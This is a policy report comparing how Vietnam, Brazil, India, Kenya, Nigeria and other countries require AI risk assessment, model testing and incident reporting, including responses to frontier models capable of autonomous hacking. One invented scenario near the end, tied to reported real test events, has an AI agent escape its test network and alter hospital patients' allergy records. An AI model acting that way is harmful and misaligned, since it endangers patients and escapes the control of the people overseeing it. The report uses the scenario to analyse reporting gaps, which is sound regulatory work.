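Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have at least one provision on assessing severe, society-wide risks. Their percentages imply about 65 such provisions. A public authority makes the assessment in 46% of them, the most common arrangement. Britain has ten provisions, Brazil has three, and Kenya and Nigeria have two each. None of the provisions specifically calls for an assessment before release, so the state mostly monitors models already in use.

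Nearly as many provisions place the duty on providers. The EU has eight, South Korea five, Kenya four and Brazil three. Only three provisions in the sample place it on deployers.

Only ten of the provisions are binding, and just two of those apply to model developers, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Brazil has three binding provisions, more than any jurisdiction except South Korea, but they are in its court and election resolutions.

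Even where someone must make an assessment, they usually don't have to share the results. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require sharing them with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. Brazil, India and Kenya each have at least one provision that requires sharing, while Nigeria's bill has none. This matters little when the authority itself makes the assessment, but a company could find that its model gives real help to attackers and correctly complete its paperwork without telling anyone in government.

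The researchers also recorded which risks each provision names. One provision can name several.

| Risk | Provisions that name it |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber risks | 21 |
| Democracy and manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

About one provision in six mentions loss of control, and about one in six mentions weapons. A general duty to assess severe risks might cover both without naming them, but whoever makes the assessment would then decide whether to include them. A company that suspects its model has a dangerous capability has an obvious reason to assess other risks instead.

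### How governments responded to models that can hack

Governments had to deal with a specific dangerous capability in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be released publicly. *The Making of a Mythos*, a paper from the Indian defence policy institute IDSA, says the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities during testing, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

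India's national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), responded on 26 April with a "high-severity" advisory on frontier models that could find vulnerabilities, develop exploits for them and carry out multi-stage attacks without human direction. The advisory named Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 as examples, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. This public warning about particular models came less than six months after the guidelines had recommended against regulating the technology itself.

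A month later the agency published detailed advice, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It warns that AI could enable even untrained people to launch sophisticated attacks at scale. Because attackers can now move faster, much of the advice is about speed:

- If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an organisation's internet-facing and most important systems, the organisation should contain the problem immediately and fix it, or remove the exposure, within 12 hours where feasible.
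- It should deal with other critical flaws that outsiders can reach within one day.
- Critical flaws in high-value internal systems should take no more than three days, and other high-severity flaws no more than five.

The document also advises organisations to use AI for defence, run simulated attacks and report incidents to CERT-In within six hours. All of its advice is for organisations that might be attacked, and it does not require developers to test a model's hacking ability or to warn India before releasing one.

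CERT-In only "encouraged" organisations to follow the blueprint, but its advice may carry more weight than that word suggests. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), writing about the April advisory, described such documents as "de facto compliance benchmarks" because CERT-In has previously required organisations to show they had followed relevant advisories. An Indian bank would therefore be unwise to treat the advice as optional, although an American developer could safely ignore it.

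Singapore had taken the same approach eleven days before India. Its Cyber Security Agency warned in *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that these models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit flaws from months to hours, and told organisations how to prepare. Singapore is much richer than India but also has no frontier developer, which suggests that India's choice had less to do with income than with having no domestic developer to regulate.

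Preparing likely victims is a sensible response to hacking, because they can fix their own software and a fix works whichever model the attacker uses. It would be much less effective against biological weapons. Governments can improve disease surveillance and control dangerous materials, but people have no equivalent of a software fix for a new pathogen. For that kind of risk, it matters far more whether someone tests the model before release and can restrict it if the results are bad.

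Cybersecurity defenders also depend on decisions made abroad. IDSA's paper argues that the arrangements for access to models like Mythos create an asymmetry while India needs to modernise or replace old systems in its critical infrastructure. An organisation with access can use the model to find its own flaws first, while one without it has to rely on weaker tools and may learn of a flaw only when someone else publishes or exploits it.

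## Who must test an AI system, when and against what standard

Many national AI plans call for testing, but they use the word for activities that produce very different evidence. A company can pass an audit without anyone measuring what its model can do. A model can score well on a medical exam and still give bad advice to a patient who describes their symptoms poorly.

### Kinds of check

Schwab and colleagues found sixteen kinds of check in the documents they surveyed. Some produce evidence about what a model does, while others check a claim that someone has already made about it, or the competence of the person checking. The main kinds of check in national AI plans are:

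| Check | What happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Testers set the model tasks and score the results | What the model can do, including dangerous things |
| Human uplift test | Some people attempt a task with the model and similar people attempt it without | How much the model adds to what people could already do |
| Safety test | Testers run the system under defined conditions and look for harm | Whether it endangers life, health, property or the environment in those conditions |
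| Red-teaming | Testers behave like attackers and try to make the system misbehave | Particular weaknesses, though never that there are no others |
| Controllability test | Testers try to stop or override the system | Whether people can shut it down |
| Impact assessment | An organisation describes whom a system could harm and how it will limit the harm | Whether the organisation has thought about the risks |
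| Audit | An auditor compares records and practices with a set of requirements | Whether the organisation did what it claims |
| Conformity assessment | The supplier or an outside body checks a system against legal or technical requirements | Whether it meets those requirements, however weak they are |
| Certification | An outside body confirms in writing that a system or organisation meets a standard | The same, with more independence |
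| Accreditation | An authority checks the auditors or certifiers | Whether they are competent to assess others |

The human uplift test is especially useful for assessing weapons risks. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 20% complete it without the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A capability test might show only that the model answers questions about the task correctly, which matters much less if the novices could have found the same answers in a textbook.

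Security testing is also easy to confuse with safety testing. A security tester checks whether outsiders can break into a system, steal its data or disrupt it. A hospital tool could pass a security test with no faults and still tell a patient with a heart attack to go home.

### How much testing governments require

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions. Only six of these, about 4%, are in binding law, compared with 22% of all the provisions in the survey. Governments have been even less willing to require testing than to require other safety measures. The researchers found no evaluation provisions for general-purpose AI in Peru or South Africa.

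Four of the six binding provisions require someone to carry out a check. Two apply to companies that build models, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. The third requires the European Commission's AI Office to assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on the market. The fourth, from Brazil, covers AI in the courts.

Of the 136 provisions, 43 place the duty to test on deployers, 40 on providers and 30 on national authorities. The other 23 set up institutes, testing programmes or reporting cycles without requiring anyone to undergo a check. Ninety provisions include self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because certain documents offer a choice. Independent checks usually come at certification, after the developer has made its main decisions about the model.

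The researchers found that most provisions name a kind of check but give no benchmark, pass mark or definition of failure. A supplier could therefore choose an easy test, record a poor result and still comply. Safety testing is the most common kind, with 21 provisions. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in a British document. Controllability testing appears three times in one framework from the Australian state of New South Wales and once in India's guidelines.

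### Vietnam's procedure, step by step

Vietnam, which is not in that survey, has a binding procedure for checking AI products. The provider first classifies its own system by risk level. Under Article 10 of the law that the National Assembly passed, a provider that can't tell which level applies can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance.

Decree 142 makes the high-risk category narrower than the law's broad definition suggests. Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* explains that, under Article 6 of the decree, high-risk systems are those on the Prime Minister's list. A system that could cause serious harm but isn't on the list therefore isn't subject to the high-risk duties.

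The draft law of 10 October 2025 (VIBonline, *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO v5.0 10.10.2025*, 2025) defined general-purpose models, but the final law does not. The Government would need a definition before it could require tests of these models.

For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider prepares a dossier on the system's purpose, the people it affects, its main input data and its risk controls. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the dossier need only contain information the provider can lawfully access and control. Providers generally don't have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. These limits protect trade secrets, but they also mean a Vietnamese company building on a foreign model may have very little to report about the model itself.

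The provider then notifies the ministry through an online portal, which automatically issues an identification code. Having a code means that the provider has filed a declaration but does not mean that anyone has checked it. In early June the portal had not opened, and the ministry had announced no other formal way to file.

Officials later inspect high-risk systems periodically, and they can supervise medium-risk systems through reports, sample testing or independent assessments. If they find a dishonest declaration, they can order a new classification or suspend the system. Sample testing is potentially the most useful of these powers because it could produce evidence about a chatbot's behaviour without the supplier choosing the questions, but it depends on inspectors who know what to ask.

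#### The conformity assessment

In the conformity assessment, the assessor checks a high-risk system against the provider's duties in Article 14 of the law, such as managing risks and controlling the quality of its data. According to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, Article 15 of the decree ties the risk management system to the product's purpose, scale of use and level of risk.

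For some systems, a registered or recognised body must certify conformity. For the rest, the provider can assess its own system or hire such a body. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows which rule applies to each of the 46 systems. Six need outside certification, and providers can assess the other 40 themselves.

The division between certification and self-assessment is odd. Four of the six systems that need certification are in ethnic affairs and religion, including software that automatically stops a person's benefits on suspicion of fraud. The other two are a robot that treats patients without a clinician confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification in certain civil cases. Under the AI law, suppliers may assess all 31 transport systems themselves, including one that keeps aircraft apart without an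 air traffic controller's approval, though aviation law may separately require stricter checks.

Many systems are on the high-risk list only if nobody reviews their decisions. AI that approves loans, for example, counts as high-risk if it makes the final decision without a credit officer and the loan is above a threshold set by the State Bank. A bank could avoid this category, and the conformity assessment that comes with it, by having an officer approve each loan. This reduces the risk if the officer examines the applications, but an officer who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day adds little protection.

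#### Standards and assessors

Vietnam's procedure specifies who is responsible, what triggers an assessment and when it must happen, and a high-risk system cannot lawfully operate without a passing result. Its main weakness is the standard. Article 14, for instance, requires providers to ensure the quality of training data "within technical capabilities", a requirement that is hard to fail. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins still listed guidance on assessment methods among the items missing.

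Vietnam has a national AI standard, TCVN ISO/IEC 42001:2025. VietQ's *Chuẩn hóa hệ thống quản lý AI* (2026) describes it as a framework for organisations to set up and improve a system for managing AI. An assessor could use it to check whether a company assigns responsibility for risks and reviews them regularly, but it would be much less help in deciding whether a particular product gives safe answers.

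The science ministry also has criteria for AI platforms that assist civil servants. Báo Chính phủ's *Chính thức có bộ tiêu chí đánh giá nền tảng AI* (2026) reported in June that officials would use the criteria to select, test and deploy these platforms. The criteria apply to the government's own use of AI and don't set a general pass mark for private products.

There is a similar problem with assessors. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) warned in May that it was unclear which organisations were officially licensed to carry out conformity assessments. This is most urgent for the six systems that need certification. Existing treatment robots have until September 2027 to comply, but the deadline for the other five is March 2027. If no qualified certifier is available by then, the government will have to extend the deadline, accept weaker evidence or stop people using the systems.

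Companies can also obtain evidence through a regulatory sandbox, where they try out a product under official supervision, sometimes with lighter rules. The authorities can use the results to recognise a conformity assessment or reduce a company's duties. A sandbox could produce better evidence than a paper review because officials would see the product in use, but it could also become a shortcut if the trial is small or avoids the difficult cases.

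#### Changes and foreign suppliers

According to VCI Legal, a provider must repeat the assessment after significant changes to the system's functions or data sources, or after an incident. Deployers must help reclassify a system if they modify it in a way that creates new or greater risks.

It is less clear what happens when a foreign developer updates the underlying model. The product's answers may change while its purpose, screens and data sources stay the same, and the provider might not know about the update. Japan has a clearer rule, which requires another check after a major model update, but it applies only to generative AI sold to the government.

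Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. They need a commercial presence or an authorised representative only if the system requires outside certification, which applies to only six entries on the current list. The draft law of 6 October 2025 (VIBonline, *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO v2.0 6.10.2025*, 2025) would have required every foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a representative. A contact point can receive an inspector's letter, but a local company or representative is probably easier to hold responsible.

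### Testing rules in Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria

Resolution 615, which is binding on Brazil's courts, requires audits of the impact assessments for AI that courts use. An auditor might find that a court overlooked a group of people whom its software treats unfairly. The duties fall on the courts, which can demand evidence from their suppliers.

Brazil's pending AI bill would extend binding evaluation duties to providers. Schwab and colleagues group it with the Chilean, Kenyan and Nigerian bills, all of which would move their countries closer to the EU's approach if passed.

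India has published non-binding advice and proposals. Its AI governance guidelines recommend compliance throughout a system's life and contain the only national provision on controllability testing in the survey. The 2025 FREE-AI framework, from a committee on AI in finance set up by India's central bank, goes further, with two recommendations that propose red-teaming and independent audits in financial services.

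India's central bank is a sensible place to start, because it could make red-teaming a condition of doing business for banks. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has told the financial firms it licenses to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Schwab and colleagues found that independent checks often come from financial supervision or data protection rather than from AI policy. But a red-teaming rule for Indian banks would not cover hospitals or schools.

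Kenya's national strategy is more ambitious. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the government plans to write local ethical and safety standards and apply them through conformity assessments and safety audits. The government also plans to make ethical impact assessments mandatory for AI in the public sector. That requirement would take effect only once the process is in place, and the strategy itself does not require any supplier to undergo an audit.

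In Kenya, it matters whether the standards come before the audits, because they give auditors something definite to check against. Without them, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same product without either being wrong.

The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would each have a regulator accredit AI auditors as competent, and those auditors would then check companies. This approach is borrowed from financial and standards regulation, where governments often rely on private assessors because they cannot inspect every firm. It would help governments with few specialists of their own, as long as there are enough competent auditors to accredit.

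Nigeria's bill also requires the minister to publish an annual report evaluating compliance and the effects of AI in different sectors. The report could show parliament that companies are ignoring their duties, but it would usually be too late and too general to stop a hospital from buying a dangerous product.

### A hospital triage tool

Suppose a local company sells hospitals a tool that uses a patient's symptoms and vital signs to determine how urgently the patient needs care. The company built the tool on an American general-purpose model that it accesses over the internet. Each hospital needs to know whether the tool recognises emergencies among its own patients, in the languages they speak.

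A useful test of the tool might start with 1,000 past cases, of which doctors judged 100 to be emergencies. If the tool flags 92 of those 100, its sensitivity is:

sensitivity = emergencies flagged ÷ all emergencies = 92 ÷ 100 = 92%

The tool would pass if the pass mark were 90% and fail if it were 95%. But 100 emergencies are too few for much confidence in either verdict, because the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 85% to 96%. A good standard would therefore specify the number and type of cases as well as the pass mark. It would also limit false alarms, since a tool could score 100% by flagging every patient as an emergency.

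None of the seven main countries has an AI rule in force that clearly requires this test. Medical-device law may still require clinical evidence, and a health regulator could ask for it under powers unrelated to AI.

Vietnam's AI law is binding and treats health as a sensitive sector, but the only healthcare systems on its high-risk list are two kinds of surgical or treatment robot. An AI triage tool isn't on the list, so it needs no conformity assessment. If patients type their symptoms into a chat window, the company offering the tool will probably have to classify it as medium risk and make sure patients know they are dealing with AI. If only nurses use it, it may well count as low risk, even though a wrong decision could be just as dangerous.

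Two other articles of Vietnam's law could fill part of the gap. Article 27 requires state bodies, which may include public hospitals, to write an impact assessment when they operate AI with significant effects on human rights or the public interest. Article 6 requires health AI to be reliable "in real-world use conditions" and leaves ministries to work out the details. The health ministry could use Article 6 to require a test like the one above.

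| Country | Who must test the tool under AI rules | What they must check | Duty to test the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | The supplier classifies it; a public hospital may have to assess its impact | Risk level and possible harm, with sample testing by officials possible | None |
| Brazil | Nobody under the courts' rule; the supplier if the bill passes and covers the tool | Nothing specific yet | None in force |
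| India | Nobody; the guidelines are voluntary | Whatever the supplier or hospital chooses | None |
| Kenya | Nobody yet; the strategy plans impact assessments for public-sector AI | Ethical effects, once the process exists | None in force |
| Nigeria | Nobody yet; the bill would place duties on providers | Nothing yet | None in force |
| Peru | Nobody under rules aimed at general-purpose AI; its broader AI law and decree may apply | No specific test for general-purpose AI | None |
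| South Africa | Nobody; there is no AI policy in force | Nothing | None |

The American developer may still have tested the model. If the model is powerful enough to fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk and the developer offers it in Europe, the developer must test it adversarially. It can run the tests itself, since even the EU does not require a third party. A hospital in Lagos that uses the same model could benefit from any fixes that result.

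The hospital may never see the results, though. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that AI companies can easily sell one model everywhere while giving full safety documents only to European customers. Keeping two sets of paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Others argue that the EU's code of practice applies to the model itself and could therefore set a global baseline. These arguments are compatible, because a developer could make the same model safer for everyone and still withhold the evidence from a Nigerian buyer.

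European tests also wouldn't show whether the model understands a patient describing chest pain in Yoruba, because the testers are checking whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks. The hospital needs a local test of the tool to find that out.

### Should suppliers assess their own systems?

Self-assessment has good practical arguments in its favour. The supplier knows its product best, has access to it and can start testing during development. A small company may also struggle to pay for independent assessment before it has any customers. Vietnam's legislators evidently expected this problem, because Article 25 gives start-ups and small firms help with assessment costs, along with free sample documents and self-assessment tools.

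The shortage of assessors is probably a stronger argument against mandatory outside certification than cost is. If Vietnam required it for all 46 high-risk systems, relying on a handful of qualified bodies could delay every product on the list, including ones that would make transport safer. A government under pressure might then license assessors who aren't competent. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* presents self-assessment followed by inspection as a way to balance control with innovation, which seems reasonable for many ordinary products.

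A supplier that tests its own product loses money if the product fails. Without lying, it can choose favourable test cases, stop testing once it gets a good result, or interpret a vague requirement generously. In Vietnam, the supplier also decides whether its product matches an entry on the high-risk list, so it can influence both whether an assessment happens and its result.

In Vietnam, providers of listed high-risk AI systems are strictly liable for damages even if they have complied with all the rules, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test honestly, but the incentive is weaker for a small company that one serious accident would bankrupt. The special rule also doesn't cover systems that are not on the list.

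Self-assessment is easier to defend when the government sets the test. For the triage tool, a health ministry could publish the measure and pass mark, require suppliers to file their full results, and retest a random sample of products on cases their suppliers haven't seen. This would need far fewer experts than certifying every product, and suppliers would know that a retest might expose inflated results.

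Self-assessment is much harder to defend for the dangerous capabilities of the underlying model. The local supplier usually can't inspect the model's training, may have no expertise in weapons or cyberattacks, and can't change the model if it finds a problem. The developer can do all of these things but has the greatest financial interest in a good result. Requiring an outside assessor in Vietnam would not be enough, because the assessor would check only the duties in Article 14, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities.

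## How AI incidents are to be reported

Testing before release misses some failures, so governments also need to hear about the ones that happen afterwards. The developer or the organisation using the system usually finds out first, and both have reasons to keep quiet. A developer doesn't want to lose customers, and a hospital using the system doesn't want to frighten its patients.

### The four parts of a reporting duty

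Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts:

- a recipient, the body that must receive the report
- a trigger, the event that makes a report due
- a deadline
- a consequence for failing to report

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to a named supervisory authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

Suppose a law required suppliers to report serious AI incidents to the health ministry within 72 hours or pay a fine. If the law named no recipient, a supplier could report to any office, and no official would be responsible for reading the report. If the law didn't define "serious", the supplier would decide for itself whether a wrong dose that the patient survived counted. Without a deadline, it could say for months that it was still investigating. Without a fine, a supplier that expected bad publicity would have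 little reason to report.

Drafters have to define the trigger for reporting before they set a deadline, because a 72-hour deadline is not much use if nobody can tell when the 72 hours began. Gomez and colleagues, whose research Schwab and colleagues draw on, found that drafters must settle what counts as an incident before they can write a usable trigger.

Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty missing any of the four parts can't be enforced in practice, which seems slightly too strong. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" or face fines. The researchers treat this duty as incomplete because it gives no number of days, but a regulator could surely fine a developer that waited a year. The missing number matters more when a developer waits three weeks and disagrees with the regulator about whether that was too long.

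### How many rules there are

Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions across twenty jurisdictions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting duty. They also recorded 78 confirmed absences, which must largely be a count of documents, since there are only twenty jurisdictions. Eight jurisdictions, including Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, have no reporting duty at all. France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law, so half the jurisdictions have written none of their own.

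Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence and only 6 set a definite deadline. Only three include both a consequence and a definite deadline, two in EU law and one in Brazil's rules for its courts.

Ten of the 27 are in middle-income countries: five in India, four in Brazil and one in Kenya. Only two of those ten are binding and in force, and neither applies to the companies that build models. In the whole sample, only the EU legally requires model providers to report serious incidents.

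The World Internet Conference found a similar weakness in its sample of 24 countries, which does include Vietnam. Fewer than 30% of them, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Vietnam's deadlines and penalties

Vietnam has a more complete reporting duty than any of the six middle-income countries in Schwab and colleagues' sample, which did not include it. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident and promptly report it. Reports go through the national AI portal.

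The definition of a reportable incident is unusually broad. In the government's translation, published by VGP, a serious incident is an event that "causes or poses a risk of causing significant harm" to life, health, property or cybersecurity, among other things. Most definitions, including the one Schwab and colleagues used, cover only events that have already caused harm.

Decree 142 requires providers and deployers to send a preliminary report within 72 hours for an urgent incident and within five working days for other serious incidents, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. They must also keep the relevant logs and data, and send a follow-up report within 15 days. The rules apply to AI systems at every risk level, so a provider can't avoid them by classifying its product as low risk.

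If a hospital discovered an urgent incident at 9 a.m. on a Friday, it would have until 9 a.m. on Monday to report it. For a serious incident that wasn't urgent, it would have until the following Friday.

It is less clear which incidents get the shorter deadline. MLex (2026) describes the decree as giving 72 hours from discovery for "serious incidents" and five working days for other incidents. On that reading, every serious incident has the shorter deadline, and some less serious ones must be reported too. A cautious company would report within 72 hours in either case. MLex also reports that earlier drafts set tighter deadlines.

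The recipient was a practical problem at first, because companies could not report through a portal that had yet to open.

The penalties for failing to report an incident are the least settled part of the rules. Under Article 29, anyone who breaks the law may face administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution, depending on how serious the violation is, and must pay compensation for any damage. Article 7 also bans concealing information that the law requires people to disclose, which seems to cover hiding a reportable incident. But the law doesn't specify the size of the penalty for either breach and leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the Government.

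A draft of the law allowed fines of up to 2% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations, VietNamNet reported. The National Assembly later dropped revenue-based fines. The science ministry has since worked on a decree covering penalties in the digital technology industry, which would cap fines for organisations at 200 million dong (roughly $7,600), according to index.vn's *draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million vnd*. The draft decree includes a fine of 10 million to 20 million dong for failing to give regulators data they require. That might cover failure to report an incident, though index.vn mentions no specific fine for this.

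Other penalties could apply if the incident also breaches cybersecurity or data protection rules. LuatVietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) gives maximum fines for organisations of 200 million dong for cybersecurity violations and 3 billion dong (roughly $114,000) for most personal data violations. For some violations, officials can also suspend a company's operations for up to 24 months, which could hurt a large company far more than the fine. However, a company could breach the AI law's reporting duty without breaking cybersecurity or data protection rules, and these penalties would then not apply.

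### Brazil, India, Kenya and the countries without a rule

Brazil's court rule requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI to another public body within 72 hours, and reports lead to corrective action. Schwab and colleagues object that the state is reporting to itself, so nobody outside government can hold it to account. This is a fair criticism, although a judge who learns that another court's software has been inventing case law can stop using the same software.

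Brazil's AI bill would extend incident reporting to providers, but Article 42 leaves the deadline to sectoral authorities. Providers would have to report incidents but would have no deadline until those authorities set one. A company that sells the same model to banks and hospitals might then have to meet two different deadlines.

India has more reporting provisions than Brazil, but they are scattered. Two are in guidelines from CERT-In and use its existing six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents. A third is in the 2026 rules for online intermediaries, such as social media platforms. A platform must notify the authorities about material involving an offence that another law already requires people to report. If it fails to act, it loses its legal protection against liability for what users post. The rules set no deadline for this report, and the shorter deadlines in the 2026 amendment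 are for taking content down.

The other two Indian provisions are proposals that deliberately avoid penalties, which no other jurisdiction in the survey does. India's AI governance guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which people could report without fear of punishment. The central bank's FREE-AI committee wants financial regulators to "adopt a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure".

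Kenya's promised reporting channel doesn't yet exist, so nobody can use it or break a rule by ignoring it.

| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law and Decree 142, binding | State authorities, through the AI portal | Serious incident, including a risk of significant harm | 72 hours or five working days, with a follow-up in 15 days | Sanctions in general terms, with no amount in the law |
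| Brazil's court rule, binding on courts | Another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| Brazil's AI bill, not in force | Public authority | Serious incident | Left to sectoral authorities | None in force |
| India's CERT-In guidelines, soft law using an existing duty | CERT-In | Cyber incident, including AI-assisted exploitation | Six hours | None stated in the guidelines |
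| India's intermediary rules, binding | The appropriate authority | Material involving certain offences | None | Loss of legal protection |
| India's proposed database | The database | AI incident | None | None, by design |
| Kenya's strategy, soft law | Channel not yet set up | None | None | None |

Nigeria, Peru and South Africa had no reporting rule aimed at general-purpose AI when the survey closed on 30 July 2026. South Africa still has no AI policy in force. Nigeria's unenacted bill, as it stood in July, covered assessment and evaluation but included no reporting duty. The survey did not cover Peru's broader AI law and decree, which could contain relevant duties.

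### Reporting through existing channels

Most countries already require some organisations to report cyberattacks, data breaches or suspicious payments. A government can add AI to one of these systems instead of building a new one. Schwab and colleagues found eight provisions that do this, seven of them in guidance. The provisions are based on rules for financial crime, cyber incidents, data protection and health breaches, and online safety.

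Using existing reporting systems for AI incidents has advantages for a government with little money. The body receiving the reports already has staff and powers over the organisations that report to it, and those organisations know the procedure. Some older systems are also better than anything written for AI. Rules on operational resilience in finance can require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, and none of the AI provisions in the survey requires this.

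Reporting rules that are triggered only by specific events can miss harm caused by AI. Banks report suspicious transactions, telecom companies report outages, and data protection authorities hear about breaches of personal data. If an AI model gives thousands of patients bad advice without causing any of these events, it may not trigger a report, however many people it harms.

A government can fix part of this by changing what triggers a report under an existing system. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes, which lets it find the AI-related reports later. Similarly, India's CERT-In listed AI-assisted exploitation among the events that firms must report within six hours. But each system still covers only its original subject, which is suspected financial crime for the Israeli authority and cyber incidents for CERT-In.

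South Korea's AI statute, the Framework Act, places duties on AI companies but still creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so a Korean hospital has no equivalent. In July the government was consulting on a notice for operators of the most powerful models, which might partly close the gap.

### An AI agent in a hospital's records

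Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent gets out of its test network, logs in to a hospital's server in another country and changes the recorded drug allergies of forty patients. It copies nothing, and the server keeps running. Three days later, an engineer at the company reads the logs and realises what happened.

The case is invented but no longer far-fetched. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed such events, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts of their own tests.

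The company knows about the changes but the hospital doesn't, so any rule that starts with the hospital's discovery is useless until a doctor or nurse notices something odd, perhaps a patient's bad reaction to a drug.

#### In Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities "in Viet Nam", but the law doesn't make clear whether this includes a foreign company whose agent operates on a Vietnamese server during a test. The company would probably argue that it was testing the agent in its own country and never meant to do anything in Vietnam. The authorities could reply that the agent had operated on a server in Vietnam.

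If the law applies, the company is clearly a developer, because it tests the system and controls the model. It may not be a provider, because it hasn't yet put the agent on the market or into use under its own name. Article 12 of the law requires developers to notify the authorities, but according to Tilleke & Gibbins, the 72-hour and five-day limits in the decree apply to providers and deployers. The company could therefore have a duty to report but no fixed deadline.

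The trigger is easier to apply. Wrong allergy records pose a risk of significant harm to health, even if the hospital corrects them before anyone takes the wrong drug. The company might argue that a test is not the "operation" of a system, but that argument would be weak once the agent had changed real records.

The hospital probably has no duty under the AI law, because it didn't deploy or use the agent. It is an "affected person", and Article 12 doesn't require affected persons to report anything. Article 12 also doesn't expressly require the developer to warn the hospital. The developer reports to the authorities, and the hospital has to rely on them to pass the information on quickly.

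If the hospital had agreed to try out the agent, it would be a deployer and would have to report the incident itself. But if the agent had been in use there since before 1 March 2026, the hospital would have until September 2027 to comply with the law, because health systems get an 18-month transition.

Cybersecurity and data protection rules could require separate reports. They may also give the authorities a more useful power, since Decree 330, in LuatVietnam's translation, lets officials order a violator to restore an information system to its original state.

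#### In the other countries

| Country | Who must report under AI rules | What else might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | The developer, if the law reaches its test | Cybersecurity and data protection rules |
| Brazil | Nobody; the court rule doesn't cover hospitals and the bill is not in force | Data protection or health rules |
| India | Nobody has a duty written for AI failures | CERT-In's six-hour duty, if this counts as a cyber incident |
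| Kenya | Nobody; the promised channel doesn't exist | Data protection or cybersecurity rules |
| Nigeria | Nobody | Data protection or cybersecurity rules |
| Peru | Nobody under rules aimed at general-purpose AI | The broader AI law and decree, or data protection rules |
| South Africa | Nobody | Data protection or cybersecurity rules |

Outside Vietnam, India's duty to report cyber incidents seems to fit this case best, because an outsider's software has entered the hospital's server and changed data. If CERT-In agreed that the duty applied, the hospital would have six hours to report the intrusion, but it would first have to know about it. It is doubtful whether India could make a foreign developer report one.

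Data protection law might cover the case even though no data leaked. EU law, for instance, counts unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach. Elsewhere, the duty to report the changed allergy records would depend on whether the country's law used a similar definition and on who was responsible for the data. The hospital would usually have to make the report, so here too a report is unlikely while the hospital doesn't know about the change.

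The company's home government might also require a report, but its officials would have no obvious duty to notify a hospital in Nairobi or Lima.

### Near misses

If the hospital corrects the forty records before anyone takes the wrong drug, the event is a near miss. A safety regulator would still want to know, because the agent might make the same error at another hospital that doesn't notice in time.

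Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. However, they counted a reporting provision only if it covered harm that had already happened, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a country has no near-miss duty or has one that fell outside that definition.

Two non-binding documents in Gomez and colleagues' sample cover harm that hasn't happened yet. The EU's code of practice defines a near miss, but the developer first decides whether the event seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the model is safe. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", because the developer sees the evidence first and also decides whether to pass it on. South Korea's financial guidelines leave less to the company's judgement. They call for a report to the supervisor when there is concern that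 an AI incident may occur and a risk that it would spread through the financial system.

Vietnam's law may go further than either, because its definition of a serious incident includes events that only pose a risk. If officials apply the definition as written, Vietnam already has a binding duty to report at least the more dangerous near misses. But the incidents that Tilleke & Gibbins list as covered by the decree involve death, serious effects on health, significant property damage and disrupted services, which sound like harms that have already happened. A company could easily conclude that near misses don't count.

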